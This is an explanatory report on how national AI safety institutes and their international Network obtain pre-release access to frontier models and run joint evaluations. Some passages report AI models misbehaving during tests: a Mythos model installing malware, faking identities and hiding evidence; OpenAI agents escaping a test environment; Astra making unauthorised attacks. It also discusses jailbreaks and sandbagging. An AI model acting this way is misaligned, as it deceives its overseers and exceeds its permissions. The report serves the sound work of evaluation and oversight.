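# International cooperation on evaluating frontier AI models and its dependence on national governments

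## Who tests frontier AI models, and whose permission they need

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. Recent examples are GPT-6 Astra, from the US company OpenAI, and Anthropic's Mythos models. Since November 2023, governments in about ten jurisdictions have set up public bodies to test such models, many of them called "AI safety institutes". These bodies examine what a model can do, especially to help hackers or people seeking chemical or biological weapons, and report their findings to ministers, other governments and the company that built the model. Few of these governments have a frontier developer in their own country. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, so an institute in London or Tokyo spends much of its time testing models owned by foreign companies, which answer to foreign governments.

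The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute) was the first of these bodies. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that AISI looks for systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones on general abilities. AISI uses the amount of computing power that went into training as a rough guide, but acknowledges that this could miss other systems that pose a risk. Models stay at the frontier for a matter of months, at least in hacking skills. AISI reports on its website that two recent open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Test results therefore become outdated quickly, and an institute has to obtain access again for each new model.

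An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Safety Institute, as it then was, used the word broadly, for any assessment of an advanced system's capabilities by a range of techniques. Four of them do most of the work at AISI:

- In an automated test, the model answers a set of questions and a second model grades the answers, using a marking scheme that human experts wrote.
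- In an agent test, the model gets software tools and a task with many steps, such as finding a "flag" (a hidden piece of text) inside a target computer system.
- In expert red teaming, specialists spend hours with the model, trying to get its help with a harmful scenario or to break through its safeguards.
- In a human uplift study, researchers compare people who work with the model against people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

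Automated tests are cheaper and quicker than red teaming. AISI's staff estimate that a light round of automated tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. Full red teaming can take several weeks. An institute that receives a model five days before launch can therefore run little more than the automated tests.

A high score is also more conclusive than a low one. Finding the flag shows that a model has the skill, but a model that fails may either lack the skill or have needed a prompt, tools or extra training that the testers didn't try. AISI's staff concede that they are a long way from being able to claim to measure the most a determined attacker could get out of a model. The developer's own safeguards make low scores even harder to interpret, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer.

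### Why a government would run its own tests

Developers already test their models and publish long reports on the results, so a finance ministry might reasonably ask why the state should pay to repeat the work.

In the AI Safety Institute's first month, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that most evaluation of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, that no common standard of quality existed, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. A company that evaluates its own product also has a financial interest in the results. Even honest developers can publish results that nobody can compare, because they can ask different questions and give the model different amounts of help.

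The other main argument concerned national security. A test of whether a model helps people build chemical weapons is only as good as the tester's knowledge of how to build them, and states keep much of that knowledge secret. The department concluded that only governments can run evaluations of this kind. This slightly overstates the case, since a company can hire a former weapons scientist, although the scientist cannot bring classified files to the new job.

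Governments also need the results for their own decisions. In 2026, a week after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, the UK government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the threat of AI-assisted hacking. It told them that AISI had tested Mythos and found it substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. It also cited AISI's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with an earlier figure of eight. Without an institute, ministers would have had to rely on a company's claims about its own product.

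The department said at the outset that AISI would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one. AISI's staff later explained that the science is too young to support that kind of assurance. They do list independence from the developer among the main benefits of outside testing. That is a fair description of how an institute judges its results, but it applies less well to what the institute gets to test, since the developer has a say in that.

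### The developer's permission and the home government's

Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but testing one before customers can use it requires the company's permission, known as pre-release access. The model is on the company's machines, and no British statute lets AISI demand access to it. The company can refuse altogether, or grant access to one model and withhold the next.

A developer's home government, the government of the country where it has its headquarters, can ask the company to keep a model from foreigners or forbid the export. A foreign institute needs permission from both the developer and that government. For the US institute, the government's permission is hardly a separate requirement, since the institute belongs to the home government of the firms it mostly deals with. It still needs the developer to agree. Its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic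 were memoranda without legal force, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

In 2026 AISI had no power to compel Anthropic or OpenAI to let it test their models before release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords in June that AISI had been among only a handful of organisations with pre-release access to both Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, which ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes as the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. At almost the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

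Later that month, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relayed a Politico report that a White House office had asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. OpenAI had just said yes to AISI. The administration reversed itself in October, according to a Telegraph account relayed in Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*.

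The public evidence does not settle whether Anthropic's permission or the US government's was missing for Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter to a parliamentary committee from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, who wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. That could reflect a commercial choice or compliance with the US government. A US official told Politico that the policy for every new frontier model had been to review it at home first, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Astra. The two explanations look much the same from London, but a British official would raise a commercial refusal with the company and a government restriction with the White House.

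Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, acknowledged that the October reversal had not changed the underlying position. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### How the institutes and their Network began

The institutes go back to a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Jackson, governments from around the world accepted a role there in testing the next generation of AI models for safety. Britain turned an existing task force into the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States announced its own institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. By May 2024 AISI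 was describing a "testing agreement at Bletchley" and real engagement from the leading companies. The arrangement was less firm than this wording implies, because the summit gave no institute a legal right to access a model.

At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Six months later, on 21 November, the institutes met in San Francisco and launched a standing group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its mission statement (2024), issued that day, names ten founding members. Kenya is on the list, although it had not signed in Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed but are not listed as separate members. The group has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), but it still had the same ten members in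 July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

In the table, an adviser is a body that tests and reports but cannot order a developer to do anything. A regulator can.

| Member | Institute | Parent body | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Adviser |
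| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Adviser |
| European Union | European AI Office | European Commission (DG Connect, its technology department) | Regulator |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, jointly with the Directorate General for Enterprises | Adviser |
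| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Adviser |
| Kenya | No separate institute announced | Kenyan government | No powers over developers announced |
| Republic of Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Adviser |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University, with the Infocomm Media Development Authority as partner | Adviser |
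| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Cabinet Office | Adviser |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); since October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Adviser |

Unlike the other bodies, the European AI Office enforces part of the EU's AI Act and can evaluate models under that law. Official statements support calling the British and US institutes advisers. The founding paper of Britain's AISI describes it as "not a regulator". When a parliamentary question in July 2025 raised the possibility of statutory powers, the minister promised none in a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The US centre works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence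 (CAISSI)*. For the remaining institutes, the evidence is a more general description. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes such bodies as concerned with scientific evaluation rather than enforcement. This is consistent with where they are hosted, as Korea's institute belongs to a research organisation and Singapore's to a university.

The Cabinet Office is responsible for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), although AISI's own website still named the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as its parent in October 2026. *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet from July 2026, describes how ministers divided that department's functions among other departments and moved responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office. AISI's official government page now names the Cabinet Office too. Some accounts instead name the Office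 for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which was created in the same reorganisation and includes core Cabinet Office functions and a new AI task force, but the fact sheet specifically assigns AISI to the Cabinet Office.

### What the Network is for

In their mission statement, the members describe the Network as a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world. They set out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. For research, they plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results. For testing, they plan to develop common good practice, which "may include" joint tests and sharing the results of domestic tests. Guidance covers shared ways of interpreting tests, and inclusion covers sharing information and tools with countries at every level of development.

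The four items in the carefully drafted statement each begin with a plan and include the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The members also act "in line with our mandates", so each institute's own government still decides what its institute may do. The statement does not require members to share results, set a procedure for a member that withholds them, or place any obligation on developers. The institutes could not easily have included an obligation for developers, because only the European AI Office has legal power over them, and the San Francisco meeting gave the eight advisers in the table no regulatory powers.

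National interests also play a part in the Network. NIST (2026) announced in February that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests during the Network's discussions. CAISI's official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The United States has more frontier developers than any other member, and its centre is thus instructed to resist some of the demands that other members might later make of them. China, the other large producer of frontier models, is not a member.

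The Network can agree on testing methods. When it was renamed in December 2025, it narrowed its focus to the science of measurement and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. It covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings that make two evaluations comparable, ways to draw out a model's full ability, and the logs that a tester should keep. With shared methods, Canada and Japan, for example, could interpret each other's results, and a small institute would not have to invent its own procedures. But the guidance is for evaluators who already have a model to test, and an institute that wants one before release still has to ask the company that built it.

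## Obtaining access to models by voluntary agreement

An institute that wants regular access to models before release usually starts with a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of what each side intends to do. The two sides must then settle which models the testers will see and how early, how much of the models' internals they may examine, how they will protect the models, what they may publish, and how either side can end the agreement. The public documents leave most of these points open, so much depends on what the company offers each time.

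### Which models, and how early

The US institute's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered "major new models", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind offered Britain priority access to "its frontier models" in the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department at the time. Neither document defines its phrase, so a company can decide in good faith that an update is too small to count. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, claimed less than full coverage in a letter quoted by Mint, writing that AISI can test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

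An agreement that covers more models would help an institute catch one that is more capable than its developer expected, but every extra model takes up the developer's staff time. An agreement that covers only released models misses those that companies use internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that internal models deserve priority, because developers increasingly give their most capable models safety-critical work and parts of their own AI research.

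The usual reference point for timing is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, testers with three weeks or less mostly rely on existing prompts and public benchmarks, which reveal obvious weaknesses. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, build software tools around it and repeat failed runs. However, the developer has to supervise them for longer and may have to delay its launch. If testers get access early, the model may also change considerably in the last month before launch, and they may end up reporting on a version that nobody will use.

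### What kind of access

Charnock and colleagues sort access by how much of the model it exposes, from "black-box" (the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs) to "white-box" (the tester can examine and alter its internals). The table follows their account, with the most revealing access at the bottom.

| Access | What testers can find out | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Obvious weaknesses, and rough ability with the safeguards in the way | Little, as the internals stay hidden |
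| Reduced safeguards: a version without training to refuse, or with its filters off | What the model can do when nothing makes it refuse | A tester could misuse this version or leak ways round the filters |
| Visible reasoning: the text a model writes before it answers | Whether a poor score reflects a refusal, deliberate underperformance or real inability | More material for a rival to copy if it leaks |
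| Word probabilities and extra training on the tester's own data | More precise scores, and abilities that further training can bring out | Testers could work out the model's size and design |
| Internals: weights (the trained parameters) and the signals passing through the model | Hidden abilities and behaviour that questions alone miss | The greatest risk of copying or theft |

Access to models with reduced safeguards probably matters most to an institute concerned with national security. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has additional safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. An institute that tested only Fable would learn what an ordinary customer can get out of the model, but much less about what an attacker could do after getting past those safeguards.

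Testers can examine a model's internals without receiving a copy of it. They can work through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can visit the developer's offices. It is less clear whether an institute should use its bargaining power to get such access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure the value of this access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and compared their results on three tasks, varying how many layers of the audited model the auditor had access to, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

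In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the model's internals. In the second, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to the internals was decisive here. In the third, the auditor had to spot lies told by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer gave most of the benefit, and further layers did not always help with kinds of lie that the auditor hadn't seen in training.

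An institute that can't get a model's internals might therefore ask for more queries instead, at least for some purposes. But the first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, and none of the three measured skill at hacking or designing weapons. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment that favours deep access. A team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team with only the ordinary interface did not.

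Testers also need documents from the company. A description of the training data helps them identify dangerous subjects the model may have learned, and the company's own test results help them judge whether they have missed something. This information is commercially valuable, so companies sometimes offer only an assurance instead. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI told METR, an independent evaluation group, only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

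### Security, publication and leaving

Giving outside testers access to a model creates more ways for it to leak. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven categories of risk, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after a test has ended. It recommends giving testers only the access that a task requires, for a limited time, with contracts to back up the technical controls. The project, which Google supported, dealt only with private evaluators, but the same precautions make sense for a government institute, which is if anything a more attractive target for foreign spies.

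Testing can also be dangerous. During an AISI exercise in 2026, a Mythos model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions and rewrote files to hide the evidence, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a human rejected the model's code and that investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic nevertheless paused some external cyber evaluations. On 1 October, the AI Security Institute published an account of how it had changed the security of its testing environment and what work remained. Developers now have reason to ask for such changes before they hand over a model with its safeguards off.

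Confidentiality can cover even the fact that a test took place. A parliamentary question in January 2026 asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Meta before release. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it is testing or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. AISI aims to publish results where it can. Developers may find it easier to cooperate on these terms, but the public can't tell when a developer has stopped cooperating. AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 became known in Britain through the press.

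Developers risk embarrassment and lawsuits if they let evaluators publish everything, but if they control publication, readers don't know what is missing. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. Goyal and colleagues report that they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report. *Embedded Assessments* proposes a compromise in which the developer has a narrow right to remove sensitive details, while the evaluators keep editorial control and tell readers whether the cuts affected the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues wrote this for private evaluators working inside companies, but a government institute could ask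 for the same terms.

The British memorandum with Google DeepMind runs for 36 months but is, by its own terms, voluntary and not legally binding. It contains no notice period for leaving and no penalty for withholding a model. A notice period would let testers finish their work. They could also repeat an earlier test when someone disputes the result, but only if the developer kept older versions running and available to them.

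### The American agreements

The US institute launched in February 2024 and had reached its first two agreements by the end of August. In separate memoranda, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on research into evaluating and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart on suggesting safety improvements to the companies, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). SC Media reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the arrangement, saying "we think it's important that this happens at the national level". Because OpenAI is an American company, his argument supports giving access to the US institute but offers little support for giving it to institutes in other countries, such as Britain or Japan.

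On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the government's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* doesn't explain which terms changed. The emphasis moved from safety risks and ways to mitigate them in the 2024 announcement to national security in the 2026 one, which also says that the agreements help the government understand "the state of international AI competition".

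The 2026 notice is more informative about how the testing works:

- Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or no safeguards. The wording implies that they sometimes don't.
- The agreements support testing in classified environments, where officials can use what they know from secret files.
- Evaluators from across government may take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from different agencies that CAISI convenes.
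- CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased.

The last figure is impressive for a voluntary scheme, though hard to interpret. NIST gives it right after describing tests before and after release, and does not separate the two. It also doesn't break the total down by company or model, so we can't tell whether any developer withheld anything. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, but one model can undergo several evaluations, so the two totals don't show which institute had better access.

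### Britain's agreements

Britain started earlier but at first had more difficulty getting access. In April 2024, about five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet let the British institute test their newest models before release. The companies and the government had apparently left Bletchley with different ideas of what they had agreed. Google DeepMind was a partial exception. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, by two of the company's staff (Isaac and Larter, 2025), dates its testing partnership to the institute's founding in November 2023.

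That partnership has since produced two memoranda, both announced on 11 December 2025. The broad one, between DSIT and the company, also covers schools, public services and laboratories. Its security section promises "priority technical access" to frontier models and fuller exchanges of technical information, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. The text does not define "priority", specify a number of days or a type of access, or expressly promise access before release.

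The second memorandum, between Google DeepMind and AISI, covers research. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data and ideas, joint publications, and studies of how to monitor a model's visible reasoning. Isaac and Larter add that the company will share its proprietary models for this purpose. Joint research may also help AISI with testing, because staff who already work with a company's engineers know whom to call when a test breaks.

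With OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI relies on what de Zoete called "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", in the letter quoted by ITPro. These arrangements gave AISI access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but not to Mythos 5.1. In October 2026, after the dispute with Washington over access, Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

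### Other institutes

There is very little evidence of pre-release access outside Britain and the United States. The closest European example is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic gave it Mythos 5 in September 2026, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, but had already launched the model's successor by then. ENISA is also separate from the European AI Office, which represents the EU in the Network.

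Australia signed a memorandum with Britain in May 2026, while it was still setting up its institute. The memorandum provides for the two countries to share information about new capabilities and good testing practice (Australian Government, *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security*, 2026). Australia may learn from AISI's tests this way, but because the memorandum is between governments, it can't oblige a developer to supply a model.

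For a joint exercise of the Network in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cautions that this doesn't show whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation on its own. There appears to be no public evidence that Kenya, Canada, France, Japan, Korea, Singapore or the European AI Office has regular access to frontier models before release. Some of them may have private arrangements, since even Britain declines to list the models it receives.

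### How an agreement can fail without anyone breaking it

A company can keep a promise of access before release and still deliver the model so late that testers have time only for a quick look. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the known testing periods up to April 2026 from testers' reports and from system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models. An AI model did the research and the author spot-checked it, so the individual figures deserve some caution.

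| Model and launch date | Tester | Testing period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access began seven days before launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least two to three days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Three working days |
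| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | Eight days |

All of these periods are shorter than 20 business days. AISI estimates that three working days is enough only for a light round of automated tests. A private group with no government backing got the longest period, so official status evidently doesn't guarantee more time. The list leaves out tests of undisclosed length, so it may be unrepresentative.

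Testers who think they have had too little time can at least refuse to give a verdict. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, decided not to make a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time, according to the system card as quoted by miclchen. Anthropic released the model without Apollo's formal assessment.

Tests of an unfinished model can also underestimate what later versions can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer one. AISI reports that the newer version did better on cyber tasks and became the first model to complete both of its "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks. Anthropic did nothing improper, since developers keep improving a model until launch, but an agreement could require them to supply the final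 version for a short second test.

Finally, the developer can receive a worrying result and do nothing about it. NIST describes the changes that follow its tests as "voluntary product improvements". If the agreement allows it, an institute may warn ministers or publish its findings, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

### The argument over voluntary access

Supporters of voluntary access can point to how quickly it started. Google DeepMind was working with AISI in the month the institute opened, and the US institute took about six months to sign agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A law would have taken longer and might have set the details of testing before anyone knew which ones mattered. NIST says it made its 2026 agreements flexible so that the terms can change as the technology does.

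The technical help that a willing company provides is an even stronger argument for voluntary agreements. The law firm Burges Salmon has summarised what CAISI and AISI found with OpenAI's close cooperation. CAISI found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, that in certain conditions let an attacker impersonate the user and control the session remotely. The demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. AISI had versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent without the training to refuse, and could read the reasoning of the system that monitored them for safety. It found more than a dozen weaknesses, which led to repairs. A hostile company under a legal order might supply the same models, but would probably not explain how its monitor worked or answer questions at short notice.

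Safeguards have improved during this cooperation. The time AISI's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours for a later generation of models, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. The improvement is not solely due to AISI, as developers also have their own safety teams and other outside testers.

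In most of these successes, the company and the government wanted the same thing. OpenAI, for example, had good reason to fix a flaw that let strangers take over its customers' sessions. Cooperation is harder when a finding would delay a profitable launch or damage a company's reputation, and the developer's power over the terms of the evaluation then matters more. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that companies control those terms whether they opt in to an evaluation or pay for it, and that independent evaluation therefore depends on the goodwill of a few firms. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Altman promised to give independent evaluators access like that of an employee. This would address many of the complaints about shallow testing, but the promise is voluntary and the companies can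 withdraw it.

Critics might also suspect that an institute will go easy on a company's current model because it needs access to the next one. The AI Security Institute's recent record is some evidence against this. On 28 September 2026, within weeks of OpenAI giving it early access to GPT-6 Astra, it reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. One unfavourable report can't rule out less visible forms of restraint, such as testers choosing not to investigate a particular question.

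A foreign institute may also find that a company's goodwill is not enough to secure access. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* cites US export controls that temporarily forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. A memorandum between Britain and a developer could not have prevented the suspension.

Voluntary agreements have, on balance, been a good start. They gave two governments early access to dozens of models and led to fixes. But they do little to guarantee access to any particular model. A government that wants a guarantee has to offer the developer something in return or be able to withhold something the developer wants. Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind rules out using government contracts this way. It states that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitions for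 them. The clause protects fair procurement, but it also means that Google could stop supplying models to AISI without harming its chances of selling software to the British state.

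## Running a joint test and sharing its results

Two institutes that both have access to a model can test it together. A small institute can then concentrate on the subject it knows best, and each government gets results it might not have been able to produce alone. In practice, "joint test" has meant several things. The American and British institutes ran different tests on the same model and discussed what they found. In the Network's exercises, one institute ran most of the tests while the others translated questions and checked answers. Institutes more rarely repeat a partner's test to check the result, which is what a government needs if it wants a second opinion.

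### The steps of a joint test

The partners start by choosing a question specific enough to suggest the tasks and the scoring. "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague, but they can test whether it can break into a simulated company network without human help. The question also determines whether they need an unreleased model. Partners who want to know if safety training works as well in Kiswahili as in English can use a model that anyone can download. If they want to warn ministers before a model is launched, the developer has to give both partners access to it.

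Next, the partner institutes divide the work by subject, language or type of test. This lets them test more in the week or two that a developer may allow, but each result then comes from a single institute. If they run some of the same tasks, they test less but learn whether a result depends on who ran the test.

They also have to settle which exact version of the model to test, whether its safeguards are on, how the instructions are worded, which tools it can use, how many attempts it gets and how long each attempt can last. These details matter most in agent tests. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British institutes under their names at the time, describe the usual arrangement in their first joint report. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task and a record of the steps so far. The model proposes a command, which the software runs in an isolated environment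 before adding the output to the record. This process repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of turns.

Before the main run, the two institutes tried early versions of their tests on a separate set of tasks, read the results by hand and fixed the problems that had hindered the model. They still missed some faults. In the main run of the British hacking tests, the model sometimes found the hidden flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. AISI's staff identified these cases and counted them as successes, so a partner who saw only the automatic scores would have had a lower figure.

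After running the test, the partners compare results, judge which differences are too large to be due to chance, and decide what to publish. In both of the American and British tests, the developer saw the findings before releasing the model.

### How one model can get two scores

Suppose two institutes give the same model ten attempts at each of four hacking tasks. The first institute lets each attempt run for 100 messages, and the second stops each one after 15. The figures in this table are invented.

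| Task | Successes out of ten, limit of 100 messages | Successes out of ten, limit of 15 messages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| Share of tasks solved at least once | 75% | 50% |
| Share of all attempts that succeeded | 40% | 30% |

The first institute could report that the model solved 75% of the tasks, while the second reported a success rate of 30%. Both figures would be accurate for the same model and the same tasks. More than half of the gap comes from the scoring. If both institutes had counted the share of all attempts that succeeded, their results would have been only ten points apart.

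Both ways of scoring are valid. "Pass@10" counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, which suits cases where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again. "Pass@1", the average over single attempts, is more relevant if the first failure would set off an alarm.

Real results differ in the same way. In December 2024, the US institute gave OpenAI's o1 model ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking challenges. In their second joint report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give its score as 45% by the first method and 34.5% by the second, from the same runs. The limit on messages also affects the score, mostly when the limit is low. In its test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the US institute found that lowering the limit from 100 messages to 50 would have reduced the score by less than 1%, but a limit of 15 would have cut it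 sharply.

Access to tools can change a test's conclusion. Without tools, the upgraded Claude did significantly worse than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. When the US institute let it write and run Python code with standard biology packages, it did slightly better than the experts. Question format also matters, and scores generally fell when the institute rewrote some multiple-choice questions so that models had to supply their own answers. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379. A human marker might have given partial credit, but the automatic one gave none.

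### The American and British tests of 2024

Britain and the United States agreed in an April 2024 memorandum that their institutes would develop tests together and share information about the capabilities and risks of models. ITPro's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model* reports that in June, AISI tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and passed the results to the US institute. In the autumn, both institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October, and then o1 before OpenAI released it on 5 December.

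Both models are now long out of date, but no later joint test appears to have produced as full a public account. The institutes tested Claude's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. They did not test o1's safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the arrangement as "separate but complementary tests". The US institute used public sets of questions and tasks. Of AISI's 47 hacking tasks, 15 came from a public competition, and its staff and outside experts wrote the other 32 privately. Private tasks are less likely to have been in a model's training data.

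The table shows each model's main scores next to those of the best model the institutes used for comparison. The hacking scores count tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks for technical people without security training | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
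| UK: hacking tasks at the level of a security apprentice | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (100% is the best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of the differences between o1 and the comparison models are within the margin of error. On the public hacking challenges, for instance, the standard error was about eight percentage points. The clearest advance was in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that none of the other models could. On most other tests, it did about as well as the other models or worse. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* partly attributes this to the version the institutes received, which had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers had to build workarounds.

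AISI also had people work alongside Claude to find out how much help it needed. In a task on redirecting a network's traffic, the model found all the devices and made a correct plan, but couldn't carry it out even with an operator's help. A score of zero would not have shown this partial progress. In the safeguards tests, both institutes routinely got round Claude's protections. The American institute used published methods, while the British one used both published and private methods.

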